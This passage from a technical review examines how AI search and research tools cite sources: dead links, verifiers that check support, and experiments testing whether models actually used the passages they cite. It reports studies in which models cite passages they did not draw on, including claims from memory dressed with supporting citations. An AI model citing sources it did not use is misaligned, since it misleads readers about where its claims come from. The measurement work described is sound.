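The models that Rao and colleagues tested date from 2024 and 2025, and later measurements have mostly found fewer bad addresses. Onweller and colleagues tested 14 models on 130 research questions. Between 94% and 100% of links worked for the eleven commercial models, which included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and between 81% and 100% worked for the three open models. The check counted blocked pages as failures.

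Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, used nearly the same classification as Rao and colleagues. They examined conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and also sent 1,000 prompts to newer models, including GPT-5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Of the cited addresses that came from search results, 0.1% to 2.0% counted as invented, depending on the system, and 7% to 12% could not be classified.

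In the donated ChatGPT conversations, the "invented" label was more common among addresses from search results (2.0%) than among those the model had supplied itself (1.0%). Since the search tool had returned these addresses, the pages probably existed, disappeared and were never archived. Gaps in the archive could therefore produce a rate of one or two percent without any invention. The 3% that Rao and colleagues measured for the Claude models is not far above that level, but the 13.3% for Google's agent is much too high for archive gaps of this size to explain.

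The available evidence on the newest models concerns web addresses written from memory. In *Octen-WebGR* (2026), six GPT-6 and Claude 5.5 models suggested pages for search queries without using search, and only 38% to 61% of their addresses were among 349 million that users had clicked. The other addresses were not necessarily invented, since a page that nobody clicked may still exist, but the result gives operators little reason to trust addresses that did not come from a search.

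### What a working address leaves open

Code 200 signals success, but some sites also return it, with an error message or their home page, when the requested page does not exist. Zhang (2026), in *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*, requested randomly made-up pages from about 1,500 websites, and 13.1% of the sites that responded returned code 200. An invented address on a site that does this would pass a check based only on the code.

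Zhang also used a simple program that does not run a page's scripts to request 4,795 pages that earlier AI answers had cited. Of the pages that returned code 200, 23.2% lacked usable content. Some showed a bot check or an error message, and others showed an empty frame that a browser would have filled in. By status code alone, 11.8% of all the cited addresses were dead. The figure rose to 16.0% after including addresses that returned code 200 with an error page or an unrelated page.

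Quick tests catch most of these cases. One combination flags a page if it has fewer than 930 characters of text, redirects to the site's home page, or resembles the site's response to a made-up address. It caught 79% of the unusable pages and wrongly flagged about 6% of the usable ones. A program can then open only the flagged pages in a full browser. In Zhang's simulation, this took an average of 5.8 seconds per page, compared with 20.6 seconds for opening every page that way.

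A false reference can also have a real identifier. Two of the fabricated references that İlter found had the correct preprint number of a real paper, but with invented or added authors and an altered title. Looking up the number would confirm only that a paper exists, so the program also has to compare the title and authors with the record it finds.

A page that loads in full may still not support the claim, and it may have changed since the model read it. Zhang took claims that their cited pages had supported in 2023 and checked them against the same pages in October 2026. Of the pages that still had usable content, 5.8% no longer supported the claim. Counting every HTTP 200 response as a successful retrieval would have raised the figure to 21.9%, mostly because claims would have been compared with error pages and bot checks.

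## Checking that the cited passage supports the claim

Most services use a verifier to check whether a cited page that exists also supports the claim. The reported share of unsupported citations can be several times higher with one verifier than with another.

### From a pair of texts to a verdict

A verifier takes a claim and the passage cited for it. In the museum example, the claim is that visitors under 18 enter free, and the passage is the ticket page. The verifier computes a score from 0 to 1 that estimates how likely the passage is to support the claim, and a program compares the score with a threshold. If the score is 0.62, the program returns the verdict "supported" at a threshold of 0.5 but flags the citation at 0.7. Some verifiers return only a verdict, so the operator has no threshold to adjust.

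Three kinds of verifier are in common use. Natural-language-inference (NLI) classifiers are small models trained to classify whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither. ALCE uses one for its automatic scores. Attribution models, such as AttrScore and MiniCheck, are small language models further trained on examples of supported and unsupported claims. The third kind is a large general-purpose model, such as GPT-4o, given written instructions for judging whether the passage supports the claim. RAGAS, an open-source toolkit, computes its "faithfulness" score this way.

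A judge needs detailed instructions. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), the prompt allows the verdict "supported" only if the cited passages establish the whole claim. If a passage contradicts any material part, the whole claim counts as refuted. The judge must also ignore passages about something that only shares a name with the claim's subject, such as a planet when the claim is about a chemical element.

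### Five verifiers on the same answers

Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, measured how much the result of a citation check depends on the verifier. Four open models answered scientific questions with the prompts of two published research assistants, OpenScholar and PaperQA2, and in a bare setup without either. Five verifiers checked the citations. The most lenient flagged about 3% in the bare setup, while the strictest flagged 14% to 18% across the setups. Every verifier's rate was a few percentage points higher for the two assistants than for the bare setup, so the range from 3% to 18% slightly overstates the verifier's effect. For any one set of answers, the highest rate was still three to six times the lowest.

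The researchers also tested the verifiers on 208 human-labeled pairs of scientific claims and passages from the SciFact collection. In the table, recall is the share of supported pairs that the verifier accepts, and specificity is the share of unsupported pairs that it flags. Recall here measures the verifier, unlike citation recall, which measures an answer.

| Verifier | Kind | Recall | Specificity |
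|---|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | Attribution model | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| OpenScholar's own checker | Judge applied after writing | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | Large model as judge | 0.46 | 0.92 |
| RAGAS | Large model as judge | 0.30 | 0.96 |
| DeBERTa-NLI | NLI classifier | 0.25 | 0.97 |

AttrScore accepted nearly all the good citations but missed almost half of the bad ones. DeBERTa caught nearly all the bad ones but also rejected three out of four good ones. Such false rejections inflate the unsupported rate because good citations usually far outnumber bad ones. If *u* is the true share of unsupported citations, then:

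- share flagged = *u* × specificity + (1 − *u*) × (1 − recall)

Suppose 100 of 2,000 citations are unsupported, a true rate of 5%. A lenient verifier with a recall of 0.99 on supported citations and a specificity of 0.50 flags 50 unsupported citations and 19 supported ones, for a measured rate of 3.5%. A strict verifier with a recall of 0.86 and a specificity of 0.94 flags 94 unsupported citations and 266 supported ones, for a measured rate of 18%. The strict verifier catches more unsupported citations, but about three quarters of its flags are wrong.

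Goo and colleagues attribute much of the measured difference to false rejections of this kind. This is plausible, but they inferred it from SciFact because nobody had labeled the citations in the models' answers. An operator can't use the SciFact figures to correct the reported rates, because DeBERTa evidently rejected a smaller share of good citations in those answers than on SciFact. If it had rejected 75% of them, it would have flagged far more than 18% of all citations. The true rate of false rejections in the models' answers is unknown.

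Much of the difference between verifiers comes from how readily each one classifies a claim as supported. AttrScore, DeBERTa and GPT-4o were each given one supported and one unsupported claim-passage pair from SciFact, and each scored the supported pair higher 87% to 90% of the time. GPT-4o did no better than AttrScore, which has 3 billion parameters and runs on a single graphics processor. The wording of the prompt also affects how readily a verifier classifies claims as supported. On 802 further pairs, a different prompt lowered AttrScore's recall from 0.94 to 0.87 and raised its specificity from 0.48 to 0.72. A rate of unsupported claims is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the verifier, its prompt and its threshold.

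### Disagreement over what to flag

A single overall rate may not show whether verifiers agree about which citations are bad, so Goo and colleagues compared the verdicts of AttrScore, DeBERTa and GPT-4o on 300 cited sentences. For each verdict, they measured agreement between two verifiers as twice the number of citations both gave that verdict, divided by the sum of their totals for it. Agreement was 0.90 to 0.96 on supported citations but only 0.27 to 0.30 on flagged ones.

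The published rates imply that AttrScore flagged 13 citations, GPT-4o 20 and DeBERTa 53. AttrScore and GPT-4o mostly flagged different citations. They had only 5 in common, so an operator who reviewed only AttrScore's flags would miss 15 of GPT-4o's 20. DeBERTa flagged 9 of AttrScore's 13 citations and 44 others, so the difference between those two is largely that DeBERTa is stricter.

The high agreement on supported citations is weaker evidence than it looks, because two verifiers that flagged 13 and 20 of the 300 at random would reach about 0.94 on that measure, compared with 0.96 for AttrScore and GPT-4o. Agreement on what to flag was well above chance, but the estimate is imprecise because there were few flags. For AttrScore and GPT-4o, its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.08 to 0.50.

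Agreement between different kinds of verifier can still be informative. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) gave an NLI classifier and three language models the same five sentences of evidence for each scientific claim and had them choose "support", "contradict" or "not enough evidence". The classifier agreed with each language model on only 31% to 38% of claims, but when they agreed, the verdict was correct 78% to 91% of the time. When they disagreed, the language model was right in 76% to 78% of cases and the classifier in 12% to 14%.

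In most of these disagreements, the classifier gave a definite verdict while the language model answered "not enough evidence". The classifier was therefore the less cautious one, the reverse of what Goo and colleagues found, so an operator can't infer a verifier's strictness from whether it is a classifier or a language model. The study also tested a cautious rule that turned every disagreement into "not enough evidence". This made the results worse, particularly on the SciFact claims, which were all labeled either "support" or "contradict".

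### Common causes of error

To save time, a program may give the verifier only the beginning of a long document. The verifier then wrongly flags a citation as unsupported if the supporting sentence comes later. Goo and colleagues warn that this shortcut inflates the unsupported rate severalfold. Their program instead moves a 600-character window along the passage in steps of 300 characters and accepts the citation if the text in any window supports the claim. A 1,500-character passage yields four overlapping windows. This method can still fail when a claim depends on two sentences too far apart to fit in one window.

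Choosing the wrong part of a document has a similar effect. *RefVerifier* (2026), a tool that checks references in scientific manuscripts, gave a small model either the passages supplied with a test set or the top three passages from the tool's own search. At the model's higher reasoning setting, accuracy fell from 65% with the supplied passages to 58% with the tool's own.

Passages that are on the right topic but don't make the claim are commonly mistaken for support. AttrScore detected this error in one of Goo and colleagues' examples, where a model wrote that a kind of fine-tuning may need further alignment training but cited a passage that only compared fine-tuning with retrieval.

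Contradicting passages are harder to catch because they share much of their vocabulary with the claim. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that the Taylor series is a finite sum, citing a calculus textbook that defines it as an infinite sum. The page is relevant, so a judge asked only about relevance would accept the citation.

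On SciFact, contradicting passages shared almost as many words with the claim as supporting ones did. AttrScore gave supporting passages an average score of 0.83 and contradicting ones 0.50. On QASA, a collection of questions about research papers, it gave supporting passages an average of 0.54 and other passages from the same paper 0.20. A threshold that works for one collection can therefore fail on another. Goo and colleagues also propose a way to set the threshold from human-labeled examples.

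Checking each citation separately fails when a claim needs several sources, as in the earlier sentence about the benefits of cycling. A verifier that compares the whole sentence with each source in turn will probably flag both citations. *DeepSciVerify* (2026) avoids this problem within a document by giving its classifier all the extracted passages at once.

Splitting a compound claim into simple statements also helps, especially with cheap verifiers. *PremiseCheck* (Song, Yan et al., 2026) checked peer reviewers' comments against the papers under review. Jev, a fast commercial verifier, scored 50 on whole comments about language-processing papers, where guessing scores 50 and a perfect ranking scores 100. Its score rose to 63 when GPT-5.5 first rewrote each comment as separate statements without reading the paper. GPT-5.5 also scored 63 when it read the paper and judged the whole comment,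 but that cost four times as much and took over twice as long. Both scores of 63 are modest because the evidence can be anywhere in a long paper.

Whether partial support counts can change the unsupported rate more than any of these errors. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models clinical questions and required a word-for-word quote for every claim. For Claude Opus 5, 97.7% of claims had a quote that supported at least part of the claim, but only 37.1% had full support. The unsupported rate is therefore 2.3% if partial support counts and 62.9% if it doesn't. In one partly supported claim, the model advised low-dose aspirin from the 12th week of pregnancy, but the quote recommended the aspirin without mentioning the week.

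The judge in this experiment was DeepSeek-V4 Flash, a large model, and its errors probably don't explain the gap. On a sample of 70 cases, it agreed with two human annotators about as well as they agreed with each other. The annotators were among the paper's authors, but they didn't see the judge's verdicts.

A verifier can also reject sentences that need no source. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) applied RAGAS to 20 answers. A human had judged five of them free of unsupported claims, but RAGAS flagged unsupported claims in all 20. It flagged advice, arithmetic on figures from the source, and the sentence "I don't have that information."

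### Newer verifiers, their cost and their delay

In 2026, several companies released "decision models", such as Jev, which choose from a fixed list of verdicts and return a probability for each without writing any text. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports that decision models held the top five places in mid-November on LLM-AggreFact, a public leaderboard with 29,320 test claims from 11 datasets. The leaderboard ranks verifiers by balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity, on which guessing scores 50%. The best published score was about 79.5%, and the top five were within one point of each other.

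Hobbs and Hinson matched that score with a system that combines three models and counts evidence against a claim only when two of them agree. It accepted 82% of supported claims and caught 77% of unsupported ones. One of the three models, used alone, accepted 89% and caught 67%. Hobbs and Hinson's company sells the system, but they have published how it classified every claim. On ExpertQA, the hardest of the 11 datasets, the leading verifiers scored only about 60%.

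Decision models are much cheaper and faster than large judges. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compares five of them with GPT-6 Sol. The table shows results for three of the six models on 2,675 answers from RAGTruth, a collection in which people marked content that the source contradicted or did not support.

| Verifier | Balanced accuracy | Bad answers missed | Good answers flagged | Cost per 1,000 answers | Delay per answer |
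|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Decider | 82.7% | 31.5% | 3.2% | $0.03 | 0.3 s |
| Jev | 82.5% | 20.6% | 14.4% | $0.08 | 0.3 s |
| GPT-6 Sol | 82.7% | 5.9% | 28.8% | $4.10 | 2.0 s |

The three have almost the same balanced accuracy but make different errors. Perplexity's model missed nearly a third of the bad answers, while GPT-6 Sol flagged more than a quarter of the good ones. An operator who wants to catch bad answers would prefer GPT-6 Sol, and one who can review only a few flags would prefer Perplexity's model. At these speeds, checking 20 claims one after another would take about 40 seconds with GPT-6 Sol and 7 seconds with Perplexity's model, though a program can run the checks in parallel.

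In *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, do Rosario and Atef (2026) found a similar trade-off on 495 claims. Jev and GPT-6 Astra had nearly equal balanced accuracy, and Jev cost $0.05 per thousand claims while Astra cost $8.93. But Jev accepted 23.2% of the unsupported claims, and Astra accepted 14.1%. They then simulated a cascade, in which Jev decides the claims it is confident about and passes the rest to Astra. The cascade cut Astra's cost by two thirds with about the same accuracy, but still accepted 19.2% of the unsupported claims. Passing on a similar share of claims at random gave about the same accuracy, so the savings came from calling Astra less often, and the experiment didn't show that Jev's confidence was useful for choosing which claims to pass on.

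A more expensive model isn't necessarily a better judge. Leung and colleagues tested eight large models as judges on 624 pairs of claims and web pages. The most expensive cost 49 times as much as the cheapest, but their scores on factual support were statistically indistinguishable. The judges wrongly rejected 18% to 47% of the supported citations. The pairs all came from one report with many planted errors, and only 18.4% of the claims were supported, so the ranking might differ on ordinary answers.

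Small verifiers can do well on one kind of text and badly on another. *ThinknCheck* (2026), a 1-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning before its verdict, scored 78.1% on LLM-AggreFact and 64.7% on SciFact. A 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck scored 50.0% on SciFact, no better than guessing. *MuninAI* (2026) tested a smaller version of MiniCheck on 120 labeled answers before using it in a private research assistant. The verifier ranked good and bad answers correctly 95% of the time for question answering, its intended use, but only 71% to 72% of the time for the other two kinds of text.

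Fetching the cited papers may take longer than checking claims against them. *RefVerifier* took a median of 634 seconds to check a whole manuscript, and typically spent over 65% of that time fetching papers. In a closed collection, simple text matching can replace some of the verifier's work. Kabra and colleagues' pipeline, which matches copied passages against the retrieved documents, took about 12 seconds per answer, compared with about 10 for an ordinary RAG system.

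A program can also use fixed rules to check an answer against structured data. In *VERITYGATE* (Gupta, 2026), models explained credit card recommendations and listed the evidence, names and numbers behind each claim, and a program compared each list with the original data. The program rejected 2400.0 because the data contained 2400.00, and it could not detect an invented fact that the model had left off the list.

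### Support is not truth

Goo and colleagues illustrated the difference between support and truth with a control experiment on 843 examples from PubMedQA, a set of yes-or-no research questions answered by medical studies. The verifier's verdicts matched the studies' conclusions no better than chance, with a kappa of 0.02, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The same verifier had separated supported from unsupported claims on SciFact, so the low kappa probably doesn't mean it was broken. The researchers conclude that it measures support but not whether a conclusion is correct.

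An old clinical guideline, like the museum's outdated ticket page, can fully support advice that is no longer right, as Zhang and colleagues note. A verifier should flag even a true claim if the cited passage doesn't contain it.

### Moving the citation to a better passage

When a verifier flags a citation, another retrieved passage may still support the claim. Re-attribution keeps the sentence and moves the citation to that passage. In Goo and colleagues' system, a program ranks the other passages, and the verifier checks the top one. If it supports the claim, the program changes the citation. Otherwise, the program marks the citation as unverified and leaves the sentence for human review.

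In one example, a model wrote that certain attacks can identify leaks of sensitive information, but it cited a passage that said only that models are trained on sensitive data. The program found a different passage about how such attacks reveal what a model has learned, and the verifier accepted it.

The ranking can be simple. Goo and colleagues use BM25, a standard search formula that scores passages by shared words and gives rare words more weight. On 1,375 QASA questions, it put the right passage first 69% of the time, compared with 3% for a random choice. Language models ranged from 51% to 76%. The best model tied with BM25 when the answer and the right passage shared many words. In the quarter of cases with the least overlap, that model found the right passage 53% of the time, compared with 30% for BM25. BM25 also can't distinguish a supporting passage from a contradicting one, so the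 verifier has to check each replacement.

These figures come from questions for which a supporting passage always exists. In the answers that models actually wrote, most of the flagged claims had no support in any retrieved passage, so moving the citation to another passage could not fix them. The researchers also warn against relying on their system alone where safety is at stake.

Zhang and colleagues recovered far more claims by having a model look for better quotes in the guideline sections that each answering model had read. This raised the share of fully supported claims from 37.1% to 85.1% for Claude Opus 5 and from 75.6% to 92.7% for GPT-5.4. Their conditions were more favorable because they had generated the questions from the guidelines and most of the original quotes already supported part of the claim. The same model judged the original quotes and searched for the new ones, so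 any leniency in its judging could affect both steps.

Like any post-hoc citation, the new one is no evidence that the passage influenced the model.

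## Testing whether the model used the source it cites

A support check can't show whether a model took a claim from the cited passage or from memory. To find out, researchers alter the model's input, run the model again and look for changes in the answer or its citations.

### Three conditions for a faithful citation

Under the full definition by Wallat and colleagues, the cited document must be among those the system retrieved, support the statement, and have a causal effect on it. A program can check retrieval against a list and support with a verifier. A single answer can't show the causal effect, because that depends on what the model would have written if the document had been different or missing.

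They therefore looked for testable consequences. If the relevant information in the cited document changes, the model should change its statement or arrive at it some other way, for example from another document. If irrelevant material is added to the input and the answer stays the same, the citation should too. Failing either test is evidence against a citation, but passing both doesn't prove that the model used the source.

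### Moving a citation with a few copied words

The planting probe, which Wallat and colleagues designed, tests whether irrelevant material can attract a citation:

1. The model answers a question from several retrieved passages and cites them.
2. A program copies a few words of a cited statement and adds them to a passage that the model did not cite for that statement.
3. The model answers again, and the program checks whether it now cites the altered passage for the same statement.

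The originally cited passage stays in the input. A model that cites passages for their evidence has little reason to switch to a different one, but a model that selects them by matching words may do so.

*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, by Khan and Bhuyan, gives an example from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. Asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model answered Heath Ledger and cited passage 1, an article about Ledger that mentions the role. Passage 4 summarized the plot of a Batman cartoon and mentioned neither Ledger nor the film. The researchers added four words from the model's answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the cartoon summary and ran the model again. It gave the same answer but now cited passage 4.

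Wallat and colleagues ran the original probe on the 104-billion-parameter model Command R+, using real users' questions from the Natural Questions dataset. The copied statements were short phrases such as "Emperor penguin". When the researchers planted them in random documents, the model cited those documents in 12% of cases. The rate was 57% for documents the model had rated relevant but not cited, and 55% for documents it had cited for something else.

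The probe measures how often planted words attract a citation, not how often a model post-rationalizes in ordinary use. The paper's summary nevertheless describes 57% as the share of citations that may be unfaithful. In the Ledger example, the model may well have used the article about Ledger the first time. A model could also answer from memory, cite the article both times and pass the probe. The rate is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on post-rationalization.

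### Running the probe without the planted words

Changing the input can affect citations for reasons unrelated to the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan therefore added a control, in which the model receives the same input without those words. They then calculated:

- attributable rate = share of claims citing the passage with the words planted − share citing it without them

The experiment tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four question sets, with five passages per question and exactly one citation per sentence. The table gives the attributable rate in percentage points. The last two columns use the same altered passages but count citations differently.

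| Questions | Passage retrieved but not cited for the claim | Passage from another question | Passage cited for something else, counting any citation | Passage cited for something else, counting only citations for the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0 | 10.8 | −15.9 | 13.0 |
| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 4.4 | −21.1 | 13.0 |
| HAGRID | 14.8 | 7.6 | −18.0 | 19.7 |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 2.1 | −10.4 | 10.6 |

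For passages the model retrieved but did not cite, the control rate is zero by design. Removing the planted words restores the original input, and the model repeats its original answer because it always picks its most likely next word. For passages from another question, the researchers had to measure the control rate. Across all the models they tested, only 17 of 7,625 claims cited such a passage when nothing was planted in it.

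The control matters most for passages that the model had cited for something else. The researchers had chosen passages that the answer already cited, so without the planted words, all 69 answers on Natural Questions cited the passage. With the planted words, 58 (84%) cited it somewhere. The high rate therefore came from how the passages were selected and isn't evidence of widespread post-rationalization. When the researchers counted only citations for the claim whose words they had copied, the planted words did attract citations, in 10.6% to 19.7% of cases. Only RAGTruth had enough questions for a reliable estimate of this rate.

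Wallat and colleagues' 55% may not be inflated in this way, since they describe checking citations for the copied statement. But without a control condition, they couldn't show how much of the 55% the planted words caused.

The attributable rate also varied widely between collections. It was lower on RAGTruth, which has longer answers than the other three and uses web text instead of Wikipedia, but the experiment can't show which difference lowered it. An operator should therefore run the probe on their own documents rather than rely on a published figure.

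Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that a moved citation could also have a more innocent explanation. The prompt told the model to answer only from the passages, and after planting, the altered passage did contain some of the answer's words. In the Ledger example, the cartoon summary then contained both the Joker's name and "Heath Ledger plays the", which is weak but relevant evidence for the answer. The researchers have not examined a sample by hand to see how often this explanation fits. They also always planted the words at the end of the passage, so the position may have affected the results.

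### Why 57% and 14% are not comparable

The control subtracted nothing from the 14% on Natural Questions, so the gap between that figure and the original 57% must come from other differences between the experiments.

The two studies used different models. Cohere trained Command R+ to write cited answers, and it is about fifteen times the size of the Qwen model. The passages also differed. Wallat and colleagues used documents that Command R+ had rated relevant, while Khan and Bhuyan used any retrieved passage that the model had not cited for the claim.

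The two studies also planted different words. Command R+ marks the exact phrase that each citation covers, so Wallat and colleagues could copy that phrase. Qwen doesn't, so Khan and Bhuyan copied the four consecutive words with the most letters, which may not include the answer. Command R+ can also attach several documents to one phrase, so it could cite the altered document without dropping the original, whereas the Qwen model could give only one citation per sentence.

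Finally, the two papers counted different answers. Wallat and colleagues counted only answers that repeated the copied statement, which were 63% to 70% of the total. If none of the other answers cited the altered document for that statement, the 57% would be 36% to 40% of all answers. Khan and Bhuyan counted every answer because they found that the copied words appeared in 60% to 74% of answers even when nothing was planted, so repeating the words doesn't show that the planting had any effect. This difference explains part of the gap, but nobody has measured how much the other differences contribute.

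### Agents trained to give correct answers

Developers now train some search agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards the agent when its final answer matches a reference answer. Khan and Bhuyan tested whether this training also improves citations. They compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with three agents other researchers had trained from it: Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search.

None of the agents cited more faithfully than the base model. On Natural Questions, planted words attracted 12.8% to 14.7% of the agents' citations, compared with 14.0% for the base model. The only statistically significant difference was for R-Search on RAGTruth, where the rate was 3.0 percentage points higher. This is expected, since none of the rewards depended on whether the agent cited the right passage.

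The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about seven percentage points or more. That is half the base model's rate on Natural Questions and more than its rate on RAGTruth, so the experiment could have missed a smaller improvement. The agents also had to answer from five fixed passages instead of running their own searches, which may explain why Search-R1 declined to answer 42% of the questions in Natural Questions, compared with 30% for the base model. The result therefore doesn't rule out better citations when the agents search for themselves.

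### Changing the fact in the source

A more direct test is to change the information itself. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) describes a program that finds a date or number in both the answer and the retrieved passages, replaces it with a false one throughout the passages, and runs the question through the model again. If the model gives the false value, it drew on the passages, but if it repeats the original value, which is no longer in the input, it drew on memory.

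In one test, the passages gave the false year 1866 for the Seljuk Empire, but the model wrote that the empire began in 1037 and cited two of those passages. In another, the passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, and the model repeated that date.

Across six open models with up to 15 billion parameters, 1.2% to 15.7% of the tested claims came from memory. In the Qwen family, the rate rose from 1.2% for the smallest model to 13.3% for the largest. The four larger models cited a source for 89% to 100% of the claims from memory and 93% to 98% of those from the passages, so the presence of a citation gave almost no indication of where a claim came from.

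The rates depend heavily on the test's design. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, 4.6% of claims came from memory when the false date was two to five years off, 8.2% when it was 18 to 40 years off, and 16.3% when it was more than a century off. A model is right to reject an absurd date, so the lowest figure is probably the closest to ordinary use. An earlier version of the test gave 18.7% instead of 8.2%, largely because the model could still read the original dates in the passages' titles.

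It is also unclear how to count answers that follow a passage while doubting it. In about a quarter of its tests, the largest Qwen model gave the false value but added that the source seemed wrong. Abbas and colleagues counted these answers as coming from the passages, but excluding them would raise that model's memory rate from 13.3% to 20.0%.

The researchers also found that an NLI verifier could not tell claims made from memory apart from claims based on the passages. They argue that this is unavoidable, because a model answering from memory picks a passage that agrees with its answer. That explanation fits ordinary answers but not this result, because the altered passages contradicted the remembered values and a good verifier should have flagged those claims.

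### Looking inside the model

Another approach is to study what causes the model to cite. *How Do LLMs Cite?* ran Llama 3.1 8B on each question twice, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant document. The researchers then copied intermediate values of the model's computation from one run into the other to see which ones made the model start a citation.

Whether the model cited a document depended heavily on whether the same name appeared in both the question and the document, such as "Uganda" in a question about its capital. The values computed at the answer itself mattered less than the researchers would have expected if the model cited a document because it found the answer there. They suggest that the model's citations may come from a process that runs alongside answering.

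Making the parts of the model that promote citation 20% stronger restored more than 90% of missing citations, with almost no effect on whether the answers were correct. Citation presence can therefore rise with almost no change in how well the model answers. The study covered only one model, mostly with one document at a time, and did not trace how the model produced its answers, so it is unknown how much the processes behind citing and answering overlap.

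### Removing passages and measuring the change

Other methods estimate a passage's influence by removing it and measuring how much less likely the model becomes to write the same claim. For one passage:

- removal score = log(probability of the claim with all passages) − log(probability without this passage)

Suppose the museum assistant has a probability of 0.8 of writing that visitors under 18 enter free. If removing the ticket page lowers this probability to 0.1, the score is about 2.1. If the probability falls only to 0.7, the score is about 0.13.

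Repeating this for every passage is called leave-one-out. It requires one extra run per passage, or per sentence if the operator wants to know which sentence mattered. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) uses fewer runs by removing random groups of sentences and estimating each sentence's effect from the results. In one example, 32 runs were enough for 98 sentences. *SelfCite* (2025) tests all the cited sentences together, first by removing them and then by keeping only them, and uses the combined result as a training reward.

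Faster approximations exist. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) reports a speedup of more than 300 times, partly by reusing earlier calculations and partly by substituting a smaller model for the one that wrote the answer. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) points out that existing shortcuts have no guarantee of accuracy and can fail when passages interact. It proposes a method with an accuracy guarantee and reports a test on a model with 1 billion parameters.

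The table compares the extra work each method requires. A run here means processing the passages and an existing answer once. Writing a new answer takes much longer because the model produces it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

| Method | What changes | Extra work |
|---|---|---|
| Planting probe | A few words in one passage | One new answer per test |
| Changing the fact | One value in all passages | One new answer per value |
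| Leave-one-out | Each passage removed in turn | One run per passage |
| ContextCite | Random groups of sentences removed | 32 to 256 runs |
| Comparison with and without passages | All passages removed | Two runs |

Each run gives the probability of every word in the answer, so a program can use the same runs to score all the claims, but 32 runs per answer would still be a heavy load for a busy service. The last three methods also need the model's word probabilities. According to Abbas and colleagues, the leading closed models do not provide these in the form needed. The first two methods work with any model if the operator can edit the passages the model receives.

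A more basic weakness of removal is that it changes little when the model can also produce the answer from memory, even if the model took the answer from the passage. A high score is therefore good evidence that a passage mattered, but a low score could mean either that the passage was irrelevant or that the model had also memorized its content.

In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) trained three models on a set of cybersecurity texts, then gave them questions with a mixture of passages from those texts and passages they had not seen. Four attribution methods ranked the passages differently before and after the training. When the researchers used the methods' scores to predict which passages the models already knew, the best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

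Abbas and colleagues had more success comparing the model's predictions at the disputed word with and without the passages. Given one claim from memory and one from the passages, this method ranked them correctly 79% of the time on average, compared with 61% for leave-one-out. But for those results, the program was given the word to examine. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy fell from 76% to 67% when the program had to find the word itself.

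That is too inaccurate for flagging individual claims. If missing a claim from memory is *c* times as costly as a false alarm, flagging is worthwhile only when:

- share of flags that are correct > 1 / (1 + *c*)

If a false flag is as harmful as a missed case, more than half the flags must be correct for flagging to help, and the best result was 45%. The main difficulty is that the method detects what the model knew rather than what it used. The Qwen model could answer 220 of the test questions without any passages, but it still followed the altered passage on 191 of them.

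### Does it matter, if the source supports the claim?

Some researchers define a good citation without reference to how the model produced the claim, as in Rashkin and colleagues' "According to *P*, *s*" test. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, call this corroborative attribution and note that it doesn't depend on the model. The same sources would support a sentence whichever model wrote it. Contributive attribution instead identifies the sources that caused the output.

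Someone who wants to know whether a 17-year-old gets into the museum free needs only a page that supports the answer. Post-hoc citation may serve such readers better than generation-time citation. Two annotators checked the answers in Saxena and colleagues' comparison and found that the cited sources supported every claim in 78% of answers with post-hoc citations and 69% of those with generation-time citations.

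Wallat and colleagues object that readers often can't judge support themselves, particularly in law and medicine, where the documents are long and technical. These readers take the citation as a sign that the system used the document, and if it did not, their trust is misplaced. Abbas and colleagues go further, arguing that a passage cannot confirm a claim it did not produce. This seems too strong, because a current ticket page that gives the age limit as 18 confirms an answer of 18 wherever the model got it.

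Their argument is more persuasive when sources disagree. Suppose the search returns one page that gives the age limit as 18 and two that give it as 16. A model that learned 18 in training may cite the page that agrees and leave out the other two. The citation passes a support check, and the reader doesn't learn that the other pages disagree.

Causal tests also help find faults. Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out that if a model misreads a passage, a support check may find no source for the resulting claim, whereas a removal test can identify that passage. Worledge and colleagues likewise argue that support checks do little to explain why a model made an error or how to correct it.

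Much of the disagreement comes from the difference between judging one answer and judging a system. A support check can catch an answer that repeats the museum's old age limit. By changing the limit in a test copy of the page, an operator could find the same problem before any visitor sees a wrong answer, so causal tests are most valuable to operators whose documents change often.

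## What audits of AI search and research tools have found

Several teams have audited AI search and research tools by comparing their answers with the pages they cite. Operators who count citations mainly need to know whether tools or answers with more citations also have better-supported claims. Few of the audits set out to test this, but most published enough figures for a rough comparison, which shows little sign of a reliable link.

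### Four search products in 2023

Liu and colleagues collected answers from Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat in February and March 2023. They sent each product 1,450 questions, drawn from past Google searches, new Reddit posts, an Oxford college's entrance exam and other sources. 34 trained annotators read the answers and the cited pages. For 250 answers, three annotators worked separately, and any two of them agreed more than 82% of the time.

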